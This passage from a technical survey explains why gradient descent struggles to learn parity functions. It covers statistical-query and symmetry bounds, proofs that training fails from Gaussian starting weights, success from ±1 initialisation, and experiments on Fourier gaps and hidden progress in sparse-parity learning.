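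When a two-layer network learns a general single-index model, the number of SGD steps it needs depends on the *information exponent* $k_\star$, the lowest nonzero degree at which the target correlates with any polynomial of the inputs. When $k_\star$ is 2 or more, SGD needs at least about $d^{k_\star - 1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

The same rate holds for multi-index models, where the network may be deep. But the theorem requires $d$ to be much larger than the width of the first layer, and it assumes without proof that the gradient condition number is moderate. One example close to a sparse parity is a product of $p$ smooth, bounded functions that each average to zero and depend on a single direction, with all $p$ directions perpendicular to one another. Its information exponent is $p$, so SGD needs roughly $d^{p-1}$ steps.

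Barzilai and Shamir present their periodic targets as an extension of parity to continuous inputs, but they prove no bound for Boolean parity itself. On bits, a sine wave of the right frequency and phase, applied to the sum of the relevant positions, equals the parity. Their general theorem allows random bits as inputs, but applying it to parity would require bounding the population gradient in terms of the alignment, as they do for Gaussian inputs. They also mention the product of the signs of several Gaussian projections as a kind of sparse parity. This product seems to fall outside their multi-index theorem, because the theorem needs the target's gradient to be square-integrable and the sign function jumps at zero.

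So the evidence that standard SGD fails to learn parities is still indirect. The proofs cover noisy or coarse versions of gradient descent on parities, and standard SGD on close relatives of parities.

### Where counting fails

All the bounds for parity in this section depend on the number of candidate supports, which is the same for sizes $k$ and $d-k$ because $\binom{d}{k} = \binom{d}{d-k}$. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 supports of size 3 and the same number of size 47. Both sizes therefore have the same gradient-variance bound, the same cross-predictability, and the same SQ bound, which is 196 queries at $\tau = 0.1$.

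Parities of 3 and 47 bits out of 50 are equally hard for an SQ learner, so this isn't a weakness of the proofs. Multiplying the label by the product of all 50 bits turns a parity of 47 bits into the parity of the other 3. A query may include that product, so the learner can solve the 47-bit problem with the queries for the 3-bit one. An ordinary network would first have to learn to compute the product of all 50 bits, which is itself the parity of highest degree.

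For $k = d$ the bounds disappear because there is only one candidate parity. The SQ learner needs no queries, the gradient has no variance over the family, and the cross-predictability is 1, its maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the difficulty in their analysis comes from the random choice of support. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover a parity fixed in advance, and they note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one after another, can learn the full parity.

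Standard networks nevertheless fail on it. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on images of a 13-by-13 grid. Each of the 169 squares was black with probability one half, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network fitted its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

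Abbe and Sandon use symmetry to connect this result to their theorems. When all the starting weights in a layer are drawn independently from the same distribution, the network treats every input position alike, so it has the same chance of success on every support of a given size. Failure on a random half of the squares therefore implies failure on any particular half, such as the top half of the image. This extends the result from random targets to fixed ones, but only among supports of the same size. The only support of size 169 is the whole grid, so the argument gives no bound for it.

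Shoshani and Shamir point out that SQ bounds imply that every algorithm fails on some parity, but don't explain why a particular parity, such as the full one, is hard in practice. When there is only one candidate parity, the explanation has to come from the network's architecture and starting weights.

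## Theorems about one fixed parity

No single, known function is hard for every learner. A program that ignores the data and multiplies its 50 input bits computes the full parity on 50 bits, and so does a network whose starting weights encode that product. Abbe and Sandon's specially built network learns every parity by SGD. A theorem about one named parity therefore has to specify the network, the training algorithm and the initialisation, and changing any of these can reverse the result. For example, noisy gradient descent on a two-layer network learns the full parity quickly if each first-layer weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$, but fails if those weights start as Gaussian random numbers.

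### What symmetry can prove

Abbe and Sandon's symmetry argument applies whenever the first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution, because the order of the input positions then doesn't matter. If the distribution is also symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of an input bit makes no difference either. A network that learns a function $f$ must then learn equally well every function obtained by permuting the inputs of $f$ and flipping their signs. Counting arguments apply again, this time to the family of these variants.

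Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, turn this into a general bound. They measure how diverse the variants are by the largest average squared correlation that any one function $h$ can have with them:

$$C = \max_{\|h\| = 1} \; \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[f(g(x))\,h(x)]\big)^2\Big] ,$$

where $g$ is a random permutation combined with random sign flips. For a parity of degree $k$, $C$ equals $1/\binom{d}{k}$.

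The training algorithm is noisy gradient descent on the squared loss, with learning rate $\eta$, a limit $R$ on the length of the network's gradient, and noise of standard deviation $\tau$. After $T$ steps, the probability that the loss is at least $\epsilon$ better than that of a network that always outputs zero is at most

$$\frac{\eta R \sqrt{T C}}{2\tau} + \frac{C}{\epsilon} .$$

This bound is informative at ordinary sizes. For the parity of the first 25 bits out of 50, $C$ is about $8 \times 10^{-15}$. If $\eta R$ is up to 10,000 times $\tau$, the chance of an improvement of 0.01 after 10,000 steps is at most 4.5 percent. With the same settings but $k = 3$ or $k = 47$, the bound exceeds 1 and therefore gives no information.

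Sign flips extend the argument to functions that permutations leave unchanged. Abbe and Boix-Adserà give the example of a function that is $0$ when the number of $+1$ bits is even, $1$ when that number leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, and $-1$ when it leaves remainder 3. Permuting the bits leaves this function unchanged, but flipping signs produces so many different functions that $C$ is at most $2^{-d}$. The argument does not apply to the full parity, because permutations leave it unchanged and sign flips can at most multiply it by $-1$, so $C = 1$.

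Abbe and Boix-Adserà also prove that a two-layer network with starting weights of $+1$ and $-1$ weakly learns the full parity. Its hidden units have an unusual activation, which is 1 for inputs between $-0.5$ and $1.5$ and 0 elsewhere. These starting weights have all the symmetries that the lower bound uses, so a cleverer argument from those symmetries wouldn't extend the bound to the full parity. Gaussian weights have more symmetry, because rotating them doesn't change their distribution. But the bound requires the inputs to share the symmetry, and rotating a string of signs generally doesn't give another string of signs. In 2022, Abbe and Boix-Adserà therefore listed the full parity with Gaussian starting weights as an open problem.

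Symmetry does give them a result about ordinary SGD, with no noise added to the gradients. The target is the sum of all $d$ signs modulo 8, and the labels contain Gaussian noise. Suppose someone secretly flips the inputs in a set $S$, of which $m$ equal $-1$ before the flip. The sum becomes

$$\sum_i x_i - 2|S| + 4m ,$$

and modulo 8, the term $4m$ is 0 if $m$ is even and 4 if $m$ is odd. Anyone who knows the size of $S$ and can predict the new sum can therefore work out the parity on $S$. A fully connected network with independent, symmetric starting weights handles the flipped problem as well as the original one. If it learned the sum accurately in polynomial time, it would also solve the noisy parity problem, contrary to the conjecture that this problem is hard. The sum modulo 8 determines the full parity, but the argument doesn't carry over to it, because flipping the inputs of the full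 parity reveals only whether $|S|$ is even or odd.

### Random weights barely correlate with high-degree parities

Shoshani and Shamir avoid counting altogether and estimate the gradient for the one parity in question. Their network has $n$ ReLU units in a single hidden layer,

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^n u_j\,[w_j \cdot x + b_j]_+ ,$$

and all its weights start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$. The objective is the correlation loss $F = -\mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S(x) N(x)]$, which is 0 for a useless network and $-1$ for one that computes the parity exactly. In *perturbed gradient descent*, each step follows the population gradient with learning rate $\eta$ and then adds fresh Gaussian noise to every weight, again with standard deviation $\sigma$.

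A ReLU unit has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the gradient with respect to $w_j$ is

$$-u_j\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\chi_S(x)\, x\, \mathbf{1}\{w_j \cdot x + b_j > 0\}\big] .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{w \cdot x + b > 0\}$ is a *threshold function*, a weighted vote of the input bits. Multiplying $\chi_S$ by $x_i$ removes position $i$ from the support if it is there and adds it otherwise. Each entry of the gradient is therefore $-u_j$ times a degree-$(k-1)$ or degree-$(k+1)$ Fourier coefficient of a threshold function.

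A three-bit example shows why the weights matter. With weights $(1, 1, 1)$ and no bias, the threshold function is a majority vote, and its correlation with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ is $-\frac14$. With weights $(3, 1, 1)$, the first bit always determines the output. Flipping $x_2$ then changes the parity but not the output, so the contributions of any two inputs that differ only in $x_2$ cancel, and the correlation is zero. The correlation can be large only if flipping each bit in the support changes the output on a good share of inputs.

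Equal weights achieve this reasonably well at any degree, but random ones don't. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for Gaussian weights and zero bias, the Fourier coefficient $c_S(w)$ of the threshold function satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[c_S(w)^2\big] < 6\, e^{-k/4} ,$$

and they prove a similar bound for nonzero biases. The next table compares the two cases for the full parity. The Gaussian column gives the square root of the bound, so typical correlations may be smaller still.

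| bits ($k = d$) | correlation, equal weights | typical correlation, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.057 | below 0.0054 |
| 99 | 0.040 | below $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 199 | 0.028 | below $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |

To prove the lemma, Shoshani and Shamir write the squared coefficient as an average over two independent inputs $x$ and $y$, and average over $w$ first. The chance that a random $w$ has a positive product with both inputs depends only on the angle between them, so it is a power series in $x \cdot y / d$. The product $\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)$ contains $x_i y_i$ for each of the $k$ positions in the support. When a power of $x \cdot y$ lower than $k$ is expanded, every term lacks at least one of these factors, so its average against the parities is zero. The remaining powers, $k$ and above, make exponentially small contributions. For the full parity on 11 bits, for example, the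 lowest surviving power contains the factor $11!/11^{11}$, which is about 0.00014.

### From small gradients to a random walk

The lemma covers only typical weights. If $w$ equals 1 on the support and 0 elsewhere, for example, the correlation is only polynomially small and the gradient is large enough to learn from. A proof of failure has to show that training is unlikely to reach such weights.

Shoshani and Shamir compare training with an altered process that replaces the gradient with zero whenever its length is at most $\varepsilon = e^{-k/18}$. The removed gradients are tiny compared with the noise, so over $T$ steps the probability of any outcome changes by at most $\varepsilon\eta\sqrt T/(2\sigma)$. Until a gradient exceeds $\varepsilon$ in length, the altered process is a pure random walk. After $t$ steps, the walk's position is Gaussian with variance $(t+1)\sigma^2$, so the lemma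 still applies, and the chance of a large gradient at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that the walk ends with $|F| \ge \varepsilon$ is also at most $\varepsilon$.

Adding these probabilities gives the theorem. Let $L$ be the larger of $\ln(5nd\sigma^2(T+1))$ and $\ln(6nd\sigma)$. If $d \ge 30$ and $k \ge 72L$, training for $T$ steps leaves $|F|$ below $e^{-k/18}$, except with probability at most $\big(\frac{\eta\sqrt T}{2\sigma} + T + 2\big) e^{-k/18}$. This holds for every parity of degree $k$, including the full parity, which earlier theorems didn't cover. The number of steps needed for real progress is exponential in $k$.

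But the constants are large. With $d = 2{,}000$, a width of 100, $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 steps, the larger logarithm is about 23, so the theorem requires $k$ to be at least about 1,660. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks already did no better than chance at about 15 relevant bits out of 30. A network of width 100 is also too small to represent a parity of 1,660 bits. A network of 2,001 units can represent every parity on 2,000 bits, but at that width the theorem requires $k$ to be at least about 1,870.

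Much of this comes from the strength of the conclusion. At $k = 1{,}660$, the theorem bounds the correlation by about $10^{-40}$, far smaller than is needed to establish failure. The lemma alone gives a more realistic figure of around $k = 72$, where the bound for Gaussian weights drops below 0.0003, about the smallest correlation that ten million examples can detect. But this figure describes only a typical unit at the start of training and doesn't cover later steps.

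The algorithm is also unusual in using the same $\sigma$ for the starting weights and the noise, so after 10,000 steps the noise alone has spread the weights to about 100 times their original scale. The lemma averages over all directions, so the proof needs noise and a loss that keep the distribution of the weights close to spherically symmetric. The squared loss breaks that symmetry by making the hidden units interact. With a single ReLU unit, the extra term in the squared loss only shrinks the weights towards zero, so Shoshani and Shamir can prove failure there too. For even $k \ge 4$, some weights give one unit a squared loss of at most $1 - 1/(8k^2)$, but perturbed gradient descent leaves the loss exponentially close to 1 unless it runs for exponentially many steps. They leave open whether a full hidden layer with the squared loss fails in the same way, and conjecture that parities are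 hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of networks.

### Starting from weights of +1 and −1

In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe and colleagues start training at the kind of point that Shoshani and Shamir have to avoid in their proof. They use the *Rademacher* initialisation, which sets each first-layer weight to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so all the weights of a hidden unit have the same absolute value.

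For the full parity, the calculation is short. Write $\phi$ for the activation function, $\chi$ for the product of all $d$ entries of a vector, and

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\chi(x)\, \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i + b\Big)\Big] .$$

Replacing each $x_i$ by $w_i x_i$ leaves the input distribution unchanged. A unit with weights $w$ therefore has correlation $\chi(w)\Delta$ with the full parity, and the size of this correlation is the same for every unit. For ReLU units with zero bias on 50 bits, it is about 0.057.

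Suppose the output weights start at zero and only they change. One step of gradient descent on the correlation loss, with learning rate $\gamma$, sets the output weight of unit $i$ to $\gamma\Delta\chi(w_i)$, and the network computes

$$N(x) = \gamma\Delta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \chi(w_i)\, \phi(w_i \cdot x + b) .$$

By the same substitution, each term of the sum has mean $\Delta\chi(x)$ over random $w_i$. The output is therefore $\gamma n \Delta^2 \chi(x)$ plus a random error of order $\gamma|\Delta|R\sqrt n$, where $R$ is the largest output of a hidden unit. If $n$ is at least a constant times $dR^2/\Delta^2$, the error is too small to change the sign of the output on any of the $2^d$ inputs, so the network has perfect accuracy after one step.

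With ReLU units, $\Delta^2$ is of order $1/d$ and $R = d + 1$, so on the order of $d^4$ units are enough. Clipping the ReLU so that its output never exceeds 5 reduces this to $d^2$. Ordinary batches also work, but training then takes polynomially many steps. For an almost-full parity that omits $a$ positions, a width of order $d^{4 + 2\lceil a/2 \rceil}$ is enough with ReLU units, which is $d^6$ when two positions are missing. Abbe and colleagues also prove a version for the full parity in which both layers are trained with SGD and the hinge loss.

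Starting from weights of $+1$ and $-1$ removes the difficulty only near $k = d$, where there are few possible supports. It does not help with dense parities, such as 25 relevant bits out of 50. These weights satisfy the symmetry conditions of Abbe and Boix-Adserà, so their bound applies to such parities with either initialisation.

### Gradient alignment

To prove that Gaussian weights fail, Abbe and colleagues define the *gradient alignment* of a target $f$ with an initialisation as

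$$\mathrm{GAL}_f = \mathbb{E}_\theta \big\| \Gamma_f(\theta) - \Gamma_r(\theta) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $\Gamma_f$ is the population gradient with the true labels and $\Gamma_r$ is the population gradient when coin flips replace the labels. The gradient variance of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compares different targets with one another, whereas gradient alignment compares a single target with no target at all. Under the correlation loss, random labels give a zero gradient, and the alignment is simply the average squared length of the true gradient at the start.

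*An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) used an earlier form of this measure, based on the average correlation of single neurons with the target. Its lower bound still relied on the number of permuted targets, so it doesn't extend to almost-full parities.

The general theorem of Abbe and colleagues applies to any network with a linear output layer. Suppose the alignment is at most $\varepsilon$ at the starting weights, and stays at most $\varepsilon$ after adding any amount of Gaussian noise that training could accumulate. Then noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss, with noise level $\tau$, reaches an accuracy of at most

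$$\frac12 + \frac{T\sqrt\varepsilon}{2\tau}$$

after $T$ steps. As in the random-walk proof, the run on the real labels is statistically almost indistinguishable from a run on coin flips.

For ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, a small alignment at the start is enough to prove that training fails. This is because adding Gaussian noise to Gaussian weights only widens their distribution, and rescaling the weights of a ReLU network only rescales its gradients. Abbe and colleagues show that in a two-layer network, the alignment with any parity of degree at least $d/2$ is exponentially small in $d$. Accuracy then stays exponentially close to one half unless the width, the number of steps or another setting is exponential in $d$.

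This theorem allows much weaker noise than Shoshani and Shamir's and bounds the accuracy directly. But theirs covers any degree that is large enough compared with the logarithms of the width, the input length and the number of steps, even one far below $d/2$. Abbe and colleagues don't give numerical values for the constants in their exponents, so readers can't calculate the degree at which their bound starts to matter.

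### Between the two initialisations

Abbe and colleagues also study mixtures of the two initializations, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to initial weights of $+1$ and $-1$. They prove that SGD with the hinge loss still learns the full parity when $\sigma$ is at most a constant divided by $d$. They also prove that noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss fails when $\sigma$ is above a fixed constant whose value they don't give. The case where $\sigma$ lies between these two bounds is open.

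Their main experiments used 50 input bits and a network with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU units. They trained all layers with the hinge loss, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.01, and repeated each run with seven random seeds. They rescaled the starting weights so that different values of $\sigma$ gave comparable inputs to each unit. Test accuracy fell as $\sigma$ increased, both with fresh examples and with a fixed training set, though the network still learned to some extent at $\sigma = 0.1$ and $0.2$. In tests with 100, 150 and 200 bits, learning at a fixed $\sigma$ became harder as the number of bits grew.

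A rough calculation suggests why. For a threshold unit without a bias and an odd number of bits, the correlation with the full parity is, up to sign,

$$\frac1\pi \int_0^\infty \prod_{j=1}^d \sin(t w_j)\, \frac{dt}{t} .$$

When all the weights are $\pm 1$, the largest contribution comes from $t$ near $\pi/2$, where every sine is $\pm 1$. At $t = \pi/2$, perturbing a weight by $g_j$ changes its factor to $\cos(\pi g_j/2)$, up to sign, and averaging the product of these factors over the perturbations gives $e^{-\pi^2\sigma^2 d/8}$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ this is about 0.54 for 50 bits and about 0.08 for 200. The initial signal would therefore start to disappear when $\sigma$ is around $1/\sqrt d$, which lies inside the open range. This estimate covers only one unit at initialisation, not what happens during training.

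Discrete starting weights are not enough for learning to succeed. Training failed when the weights were drawn from $\{-2, -1, 1, 2\}$, and also when a half, a third or a fifth of the $\pm 1$ weights were set to zero. The sparse weights fail because a hidden unit with a zero weight on even one bit has exactly zero correlation with the full parity. With a fifth of the weights at zero, only about one unit in 70,000 has nonzero weights on all 50 bits, and the first layer has 512 units. With continuous uniform noise around $\pm 1$, as with Gaussian noise, learning succeeded at $\sigma = 0.1$ and failed at $\sigma = 1$.

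These experiments used deeper networks than the theorems cover, and a different loss. A two-layer network with 512 hidden units and the squared loss gave similar results. Abbe and colleagues also computed the gradient alignment of a single ReLU unit under the hinge loss for up to 40 bits. The alignment appeared to fall polynomially with $d$ for weights of $\pm 1$ and faster than any polynomial for Gaussian weights. Training the unit on random labels for two or five steps didn't increase the alignment, so the failure proof may extend to the hinge loss. For sparse parities of degree 3 and 5 on 50 bits, the two initialisations didn't differ significantly, because the slow part is finding the support, the set of bits the parity depends on.

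### Flatness without bad local minima

Training could stop because the gradient is tiny or because it reaches a poor local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse. Barzilai and Shamir contrast loss landscapes that are too flat with landscapes full of such minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that progress on parity can be nearly impossible from some points even when there are no bad minima.

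Furman and colleagues study *tree tensor networks*, which combine the inputs pairwise or in small groups up a tree. Each node has a trainable table of numbers and computes a function that is linear in each of its inputs separately. The network can represent the full parity by computing an XOR at every node. They prove that for any target the network can represent exactly, every local minimum of the average squared loss is a global minimum, provided its weights have the smallest possible norm among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps preserves this condition if it holds at the start. Without the condition, local minima that are not global can exist, but every suboptimal point still has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem about local minima.

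For the full parity, they examine the point $\theta_0$ where every entry of every table is one half. The network then gives equal weight to "even" and "odd" whatever the input. This is a critical point, so the gradient is zero, and near it the loss satisfies

$$L(\theta) - L(\theta_0) \ge -K\, \|\theta - \theta_0\|^{d/2 + 1}$$

for some constant $K$. The exponent comes from the structure of the tree, which has $d/2$ nodes reading two input bits each, and a root. Unless all of these nodes change together, the correlation with the parity stays exactly zero. For 32 bits, the possible gain grows at most as the 17th power of the distance, so halving the distance divides the bound by about 131,000. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order is higher still, at $d - 2$ instead of $d/2$, and have checked this numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

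At an ordinary saddle point, a small displacement in a downhill direction grows exponentially, so training escapes quickly. If the loss instead falls as the 17th power of the displacement, the escape time scales as the inverse 15th power of the initial displacement. Starting half as far from the saddle then makes the escape take about 33,000 times as long.

This result shows that failure to learn a parity is not in itself evidence of bad local minima, but it leaves most of the question open for ordinary networks. ReLU networks are not tree tensor networks, and some of them do have bad local minima. The result also describes the neighbourhood of one special point, and Furman and colleagues don't prove that training from random weights comes near that point or stays there for long. Shoshani and Shamir's result is closer to practice. They show that the gradient of their ReLU network is tiny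 at almost every point that a random start is likely to produce.

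## How gradient descent finds a small hidden subset

The proofs that training fails from Gaussian starting weights rely on correlations that shrink exponentially with the degree. For a parity of three or four bits, these correlations are small but measurable, and ordinary training can learn from them.

### Fifteen networks that learn sparse parities

In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested 15 main types of network. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or the $k$-th power as the activation. Eight were single units with an activation, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, that lets one unit represent the parity. The last, a *PolyNet*, multiplies $k$ weighted sums of the inputs together.

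They trained each type on 10, 20 and 30 input bits with 2, 3 and 4 relevant bits. For each problem, they tried three loss functions, three initialisations (uniform, Gaussian and $\pm 1$) and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Every combination met their lenient success criterion, which required only 5 of 25 runs to succeed within 100,000 steps. With large enough batches, nearly all runs succeeded.

Three other types of network were less reliable. Networks with only $k$ hidden units, the minimum width, needed batches of at least 16. A small transformer, the architecture behind language models, needed the same minimum batch size and the Adam optimiser instead of plain SGD.

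Accuracy plateaued for a long time and then rose suddenly in all but the wide networks with the $k$-th-power activation, whose error fell steadily from the start. Barak and colleagues also measured the median training time of selected network types on 10 to 40 bits at degrees from 2 to 8. On small problems, training time grew as a power of $d$, with an exponent roughly proportional to $k$.

A network with 100 ReLU units learned a 3-bit parity on 50 bits even when 49 percent of the training labels were flipped at random, though it needed many more steps. The network therefore can't be carrying out Gaussian elimination, which a single wrong label can ruin.

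### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD finds the right support by random search, although one would expect such a search to produce the same flat accuracy curve with a sudden jump.

If training were a random search with the same small chance of success on each guess, about 1 percent of runs, or 10,000 in a million, would finish within the first hundredth of the average time. In a million actual training runs, none finished much earlier than the median.

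The starting weights also largely determine how long training takes. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches had similar loss curves and finished at similar times. If batch noise drove the search, those times would vary widely.

Experiments on 3-bit parities of 30, 40 and 50 bits varied the network's width from 1 to 3 million units, with 1,000 runs per setting. Training times stopped improving at large widths, and extra units helped mainly by making very slow runs rarer. If the network were searching at random, its units would act as parallel attempts, so a network ten times as wide should finish about ten times sooner.

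Finally, the exponent in the training time got worse as $d$ grew. Guessing supports of size $k$ takes about $\binom{d}{k}$ attempts at any $d$, so its exponent wouldn't worsen like this. Guessing weights at random would be far slower than guessing supports, because the starting distribution isn't biased toward sparse functions and the probability of drawing weights close to a solution is exponentially small in $d$.

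### The Fourier gap

The alternative explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal about the support from the start. The simplest case is a single ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1 and no bias, trained with the correlation loss on an odd number of bits. A small step of gradient descent changes weight $i$ in proportion to

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\chi_S(x)\, x_i\, \mathbf 1\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0\}\big] .$$

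The indicator equals $\frac12 + \frac12 \mathrm{Maj}(x)$, where $\mathrm{Maj}$ is the majority vote of the bits. The factor $x_i$ again removes $i$ from the support or adds it. For $k \ge 2$ the constant $\frac12$ averages out, which leaves

$$g_i = \begin{cases} \frac12\, \widehat{\mathrm{Maj}}(S \setminus \{i\}) & \text{if } i \in S, \\[2pt] \frac12\, \widehat{\mathrm{Maj}}(S \cup \{i\}) & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

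So the gradient for the weight on a relevant bit is half of a Fourier coefficient of the majority function over a set of $k-1$ bits. For an irrelevant bit, the set has $k+1$ bits.

When $d = 5$ and $S = \{1, 2\}$, the product $\chi_S(x)x_1$ for the relevant bit 1 is just $x_2$. Of the 16 inputs with a positive sum, 11 have $x_2 = +1$ and 5 have $x_2 = -1$, so $g_1 = (11 - 5)/32 = 3/16$. For the irrelevant bit 3, the product is $x_1x_2x_3$, which is positive on 7 of those 16 inputs and negative on 9, so $g_3 = -2/32 = -1/16$. By symmetry, the gradient is $3/16$ for both relevant bits and $-1/16$ for the other three, so it identifies $S$ even though the unit can't represent the parity.

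Barak and colleagues call this difference in absolute size a *Fourier gap*. If the gap is $\gamma$ and every entry of the estimated gradient is accurate to within $\gamma/2$, the $k$ entries largest in absolute size are exactly those in the support.

For even $k$, the ratio between the two sizes is $(d-k)/(k-1)$. The next table gives the values for 51 bits. It also gives the number of examples at which the sampling error in one entry equals the signal from a relevant bit. Reliably identifying the relevant bits takes several times more examples, because all 51 entries must be accurate at once.

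| degree $k$ | relevant bit | irrelevant bit | examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 94 million |
| 8 | 0.0000081 | 0.0000013 | 7.6 billion |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 0.00000029 | 290 billion |

A majority vote treats all bits alike, so its Fourier coefficients on all $\binom{d}{k-1}$ sets of size $k-1$ are equal. By Parseval's identity, their squares sum to at most 1, so none can exceed $\binom{d}{k-1}^{-1/2}$ in magnitude, which for fixed $k$ is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. When $k-1$ is odd, the coefficients are also of this order, because sets of each small odd size carry a substantial share of majority's total squared weight. Since sampling error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, finding the support takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

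The ratio of relevant to irrelevant entries, in absolute value, falls as the degree rises and reaches 1 at $k = (d+1)/2$. For 51 bits, this is $k = 26$, where both have an absolute value of about $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$ and differ only in sign.

### Odd degrees and other starting weights

When $k$ is odd, the calculation fails because the gradient is zero on every weight. Flipping every bit flips a majority vote, so the majority function's coefficients on sets of even size are all zero. These include the coefficients on sets of size $k-1$ and $k+1$, since both numbers are even.

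A bias term restores the signal by moving the unit's threshold away from an even split between $+1$ and $-1$ bits. For example, with $d = 7$, $k = 3$ and a bias of 2, the unit is active whenever at least three of the seven bits are $+1$, and $g_i$ is $-5/128$ on relevant bits and $3/128$ on irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues found that some of their setups failed for odd $k$ without biases. Fixed and trainable biases both solve the problem.

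Starting weights of $+1$ and $-1$ give the same absolute values as weights of 1. No such formula exists for uniform and Gaussian weights, so the researchers computed the gaps for $d = 15$ by going through all inputs. The gaps were often comparable to those of majority. This is consistent with Shoshani and Shamir's proof that Gaussian weights fail, because their bound is exponential in $k$ and is weak at degree 3 or 4.

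### From the support to a trained network

After finding the support, a network must still learn the parity itself. Barak and colleagues prove that a whole network can learn the parity for even $k$ when $d$ is odd and sufficiently large. The network has $2^k k$ ReLU units, up to a logarithmic factor, and its weights start at $\pm 1$. Its training uses the hinge loss and an unusual schedule.

In the first step, full weight decay erases the starting weights of the hidden layer, so each unit's new weights are a multiple of its gradient. If a unit's starting weights on the support all had the right sign, its new weights there are close to $1/(2k)$, and the rest are close to zero. The unit's output then depends almost entirely on the sum of the relevant bits. A given unit has the right signs with probability $2^{-k}$, so the width has to grow as $2^k$. The biases differ between units, so a combination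 of units can form the zigzag that turns the sum into a parity. After the first step only the output weights change, and finding good ones is an easy convex problem.

This theorem requires batches of order $d^k$ instead of $d^{k-1}$ because each irrelevant weight keeps a small sampling error. There are nearly $d$ of these errors, and their combined effect on the unit's input is about $\sqrt d$ times the effect of one. Keeping the combined effect small requires a gradient estimate $\sqrt d$ times as precise, which takes $d$ times as many examples. The output layer also needs a number of steps proportional to $d$, so the total is about $d^{k+1}$ examples.

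Narrow networks must learn the support. A method that only reweights a fixed set of features needs about $\binom{d}{k}$ of them to cover all parities with moderate weights, which is 27,405 features for $k = 4$ and $d = 30$. The smallest ReLU network in the main experiments learned this problem with only 10 hidden units, or about 320 parameters.

In deep networks, the gradient signal can depend on several layers at once. With $z^2$ as the activation, a unit's derivative is linear in the input, so it is uncorrelated with any product of two or more bits. If such a layer is trained alone, its gradient is zero for every parity of degree above 2. Barak and colleagues nevertheless trained three-layer networks of this kind on parities of up to 4 bits and four-layer networks on parities of up to 6 bits, and all ten runs of each setting succeeded. When all layers train together, an early layer's gradient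 also contains the derivatives of the later layers, and their product with the unit's own derivative has a high enough degree to correlate with the parity.

### Progress behind a flat loss

Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified PolyNet to explain exactly why accuracy jumps even though the support emerges gradually. They divide the input into $k$ blocks of $d/k$ bits, each with one relevant bit. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for all irrelevant weights. For the relevant weight in each block, it is, up to sign, the product of the relevant weights in all the other blocks.

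If the relevant weights all start at 1, they remain equal. With infinitesimal steps, their common value $v$ satisfies

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}, \qquad v(t) = \big(1 - (k-2)t\big)^{-1/(k-2)} \quad \text{for } k \ge 3 .$$

$v$ grows slowly at first, then accelerates sharply and goes to infinity at $t = 1/(k-2)$. The irrelevant weights stay at $\pm 1$, but they add noise of size about $\sqrt{d/k}$ to each block's sum. Accuracy hardly changes until $v$ is comparable to that noise. With $k = 4$ and blocks of 100 bits, accuracy reaches 51 percent when $v$ is about 4.9, after 96 percent of the training time has passed. The plateau takes up an even larger share of that time with longer blocks.

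SGD also learns the parity in this model with batches of any size, even a single example, if the learning rate schedule is suitable and the product of the relevant starting weights is positive. It takes about $(d/k)^{2k-1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, which is far more than $d^{k-1}$ but still polynomial in $d$ for fixed $k$.

In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues looked for *progress measures*, quantities computed from the current state of training that help predict the remaining training time. Memoryless random guessing has none. The most direct measure is the size of the weights on the relevant inputs. In a single sine unit and in a ReLU network of width 10, these weights grew steadily while the loss was flat, and the loss fell only once they were larger than all the irrelevant weights.

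Another measure, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value, doesn't require knowing the support. Early in training, each weight behaves roughly like a random walk with a slight drift given by the population gradient. After $t$ steps, the random part grows as $\sqrt t$ and the drift as $t$, so the drift eventually dominates. The measured distance was clearly larger than a random walk without drift would produce, even while loss and accuracy were not improving.

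The Fourier gap also changes during training. For a sine unit, it started out positive but somewhat smaller than the majority gap, then grew, which the theory doesn't explain. Changes in the weights can also hurt learning, because successive gradients no longer measure quite the same signal. Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift makes the exponents worse at larger $d$. They kept the learning rate constant in those runs, which may partly explain the slowdown.

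### Learning with about $d^{k-1}$ examples

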